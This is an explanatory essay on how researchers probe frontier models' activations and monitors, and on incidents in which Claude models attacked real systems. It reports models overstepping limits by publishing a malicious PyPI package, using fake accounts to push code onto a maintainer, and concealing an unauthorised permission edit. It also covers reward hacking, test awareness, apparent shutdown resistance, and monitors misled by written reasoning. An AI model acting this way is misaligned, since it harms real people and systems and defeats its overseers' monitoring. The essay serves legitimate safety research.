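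## Inspecting frontier models and models that misbehaved unprompted

Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested, but they had no known answer to check the result against because nobody had planted a flaw in the model.

### Making a model less suspicious

The steering raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, but it is less clear what the subtraction removed. If the prompt that suggested a test was also more formal than the one that suggested real use, the direction would include formality. If the model is also more careful in formal conversations, subtracting the direction would make it less careful even if its suspicion of being tested did not affect its behaviour. Researchers can reduce this problem by building several directions from differently worded prompts. If they all have the same effect, the wording of any one pair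 is a less likely explanation.

As in the Sokoban experiments, researchers also need to test random directions of the same size for comparison, because any large enough disturbance might weaken a model's good behaviour.

The experiment gave developers a good reason to distrust the original 0%, even though it didn't establish the true rate. The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because the tests put the model in unusually tempting situations. The result also depends on the strength of the steering. The model stays suspicious if the steering is too weak and may stop making sense if it is too strong. The true rate could also be higher than 8%, because the model might represent its suspicion along other directions that the subtraction didn't remove. Anthropic included similar experiments in its 2026 assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

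### Signals of cheating

A model that recognises a test may also look for a way to cheat on it. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50–96% of runs across three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common benchmarks for agents. The paper's broad description of reward hacking covers copying a solution from memory, but also recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests, both of which a model can do while still solving the problem honestly.

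The researchers looked for an internal signal of reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial code examples. An example might pair a function that just returns a test's expected answers with one that calculates them. To check what the resulting direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-processing network that secretly stored information it would need later.

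These passages have little in common with short code examples, so the direction seems to track something more general than a pattern in code. But it can also activate when a model is only reading about cheating. Apollo Research's deception probe similarly sometimes fired on honest confessions. A useful monitor has to distinguish an agent that exploits a faulty test from one that reports the fault.

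Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed, and that they also worked well on data unlike their training data. If this holds up, it answers the main criticism of earlier deception probes, which often did no better than a careful reader and failed on unfamiliar examples. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

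False alarms are less of a problem for common behaviour than for rare lies. If half of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking, a probe with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate raises 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones. But the false-positive rate is hard to measure when few runs are honest. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, researchers need 299 honest runs without a false alarm. If 96% of runs involve reward hacking, getting that many honest runs takes about 7,500 runs in total.

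Detecting reward hacking from a model's activations is also easier than preventing it. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* examined agents in simulated household and online shopping environments. Models trained on examples of reward hacking carried the tendency into their actions, especially when the environment offered a reward they could exploit. The study concludes that developers can't rely on activations alone to prevent this and also need to know what opportunities the agent has for reward hacking.

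Goodfire suggests using alarms to find impossible tasks and broken training environments so that developers can fix them. This seems like one of the better uses of an imperfect probe, because a person can check whether a task is broken without knowing the model's internal reasoning.

### Screening every conversation

Developers can run a monitor on every conversation only if it needs little computing power. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, it first scanned for clues such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan had flagged, about 2% of the total.

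A probe can be an even simpler first stage because it uses activations the model has already computed. If an activation has 8,000 numbers, a linear probe needs 8,000 multiplications per token. A separate language model that uses 8 billion weights per token needs roughly 8 billion, a million times as many. Probes that combine several layers or many tokens need more computing power, but usually still far less than a second language model.

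Anthropic's released models run with classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests with these classifiers off, Anthropic checked whether the classifiers would have stopped them. The classifier versions for three models all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The researchers then removed the instructions and examined probe scores for the models' actions alone. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, and every classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet.

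These probes detect hacking. This is easier than detecting deception because a person can usually recognise hacking in the text, so developers can label examples without guessing what a model believes. But legitimate security tests also require hacking, and Anthropic leaves the classifiers off in such tests because they flag so much. A probe can therefore be very good at detecting dangerous activity without helping developers tell authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

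### An attack that nobody had staged

Anthropic's assessment, published in September 2026, covers four incidents. The prompts described hacking exercises without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It read that someone at the company regularly installed a Python package that didn't exist yet, so it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security vendor's database.

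Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

Most of the evidence behind this change came from transcripts and from experiments that replayed them. In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but the history of the task seems to have biased how it interpreted it.

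The researchers also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, then let the model continue. When they added signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

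Another experiment tested a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started.

Mythos 5 had also attacked a real person during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. It submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The maintainer never approved it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

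*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed this attack in a simulation. A long-running agent periodically receives a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

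This gap between what the model says when asked and what it does matters to anyone who wants to audit a model by interviewing it. The researchers found it by comparing the model's answers with its actions, which didn't require access to activations.

### What the activations added

Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Mythos 5 sincerely mistook the internet for a simulation, so it looked for signs of unwritten doubt with two tools. One, the template lens, measures how closely a new activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word in a large collection of text. A strong resemblance for "perhaps" suggests that the model is in a state where it might often write "perhaps", even if it writes something else this time.

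Words for uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", had slightly raised scores at 11.6% of token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The difference could reflect some doubt, but most of the signal also appears in the control text.

The other tool was the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the descriptions suggested that something was real, although the surrounding text contained no doubts about the simulation. For instance, the model wrote that it was filling in a test card number at a simulated checkout, while the description mentioned a real Stripe payment page.

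That page was real and presumably looked real, so the description might reflect how the page looked, even if the model believed it was part of a very convincing simulation. It would help to know how often the same method produces such descriptions in a test that really is simulated. If the rate there were 15% of actions, the 19% would be very weak evidence of hidden doubt, but if it were 1%, the evidence would be much stronger.

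Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told researchers that its actions were harmless, and found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of them (4%). It counted an answer only if the signal appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five separately generated sets of descriptions. Repeating the descriptions makes a random invention less likely, but doesn't rule out a consistent misreading. Anthropic suggests that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

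The internal research model involved in another incident provided a partial control. Researchers found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable signal when it admitted the targets were real and stopped. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so the innocent explanation predicts the same result.

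Anthropic describes the internal evidence about Mythos 5 as inconclusive by itself, but says it weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Its researchers had the most experience interpreting the written reasoning and the answers to questions, so they trusted these more than the activations or the replay experiments. This ranking is understandable, but trusting the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. The replay experiments seem the strongest evidence here because they show how the model's actions change when the evidence or instructions change. Anthropic could have reached its main conclusions, that Mythos 5 was reckless and reasoned in a biased way, without looking at any activations.

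Internal evidence was more informative in a case that Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes. Claude Mythos Preview injected code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it was not supposed to make, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and a tool that translates activations into language described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic emphasised that such behaviour was extremely rare.

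Anthropic also had some warning about Mythos 5 from internal analyses. In its pre-release assessment, it wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user and that the model's internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. But the same assessment rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as that in the PyPI incident. Developers who find that a model represents an action as wrong still can't tell from this how far it will go when a task turns out to be impossible.

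### Why written reasoning is becoming less reliable

The incidents show that written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as a person. Anthropic tested a monitor that uses a language model to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

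Hiding a model's reasoning from monitors doesn't always work. The same system would have caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm it had caused. When the monitor saw only the actions and their results, it flagged nothing. A monitor that reads activations could help in both situations, provided it doesn't repeat the errors in the model's written argument.

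Models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the models may have considered the harm without writing about it, or not considered it at all. The transcripts don't show which. Developers would need to change how a model acts on its knowledge if it had considered the harm, but might only need to make it consider the consequences if it hadn't.

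Goodfire cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra as evidence that newer models are better at controlling their written reasoning. Goodfire also says that models involved in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Anthropic had already used natural language autoencoders to find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so.

Replay experiments have a similar problem, because they work only if a model treats the replay as real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the attack because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also found that Opus 5.5 behaved much better than earlier Claude models, but think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment.

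XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about such improvements. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the AI Security Institute can't rule out that newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment could help settle this. If a newer model kept refusing to attack after researchers subtracted several directions for evaluation awareness, better training would be a more likely explanation. If it began to attack, they would still have to check whether the subtraction had damaged its judgement in some other way.

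### Questions that a clearer prompt can answer

Researchers can sometimes explain alarming behaviour without looking inside the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated experiments in which models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish their tasks. The team read the models' reasoning and found that the models were treating the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the resistance disappeared. Conflicting instructions explained the behaviour in this setting, although it had looked like self-preservation, so there was little reason to search the activations for such a drive.

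In a similar incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When Anthropic replayed the moment the model found the company's website, the model acted against the site in about 69% of runs. Adding a record that the business had existed for years hardly changed the rate (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read information. An explicit prohibition lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it had permission.

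Mythos 5 is a harder case because it stopped following clear instructions after a few turns. Researchers can show that a reminder stops the behavior, but this doesn't explain why it came back. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training and found no single root cause. One likely contributor is that Anthropic had left out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version trained with more exercises designed to teach such limits averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The exercises seem to help, but they didn't eliminate the bias.

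An explanation of one incident also doesn't rule out other causes of the same behaviour, so it can be evidence against a model but can't show that the model is safe. When Anthropic began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that its target was real, the model backed down in every run. In another experiment, the researchers replayed the period in which the model was deciding whether the internet was real, and gave it only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. The model left those targets alone, but in every run it continued the task by looking for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic expects that this could lead the model to mistake another real system for part of the exercise.
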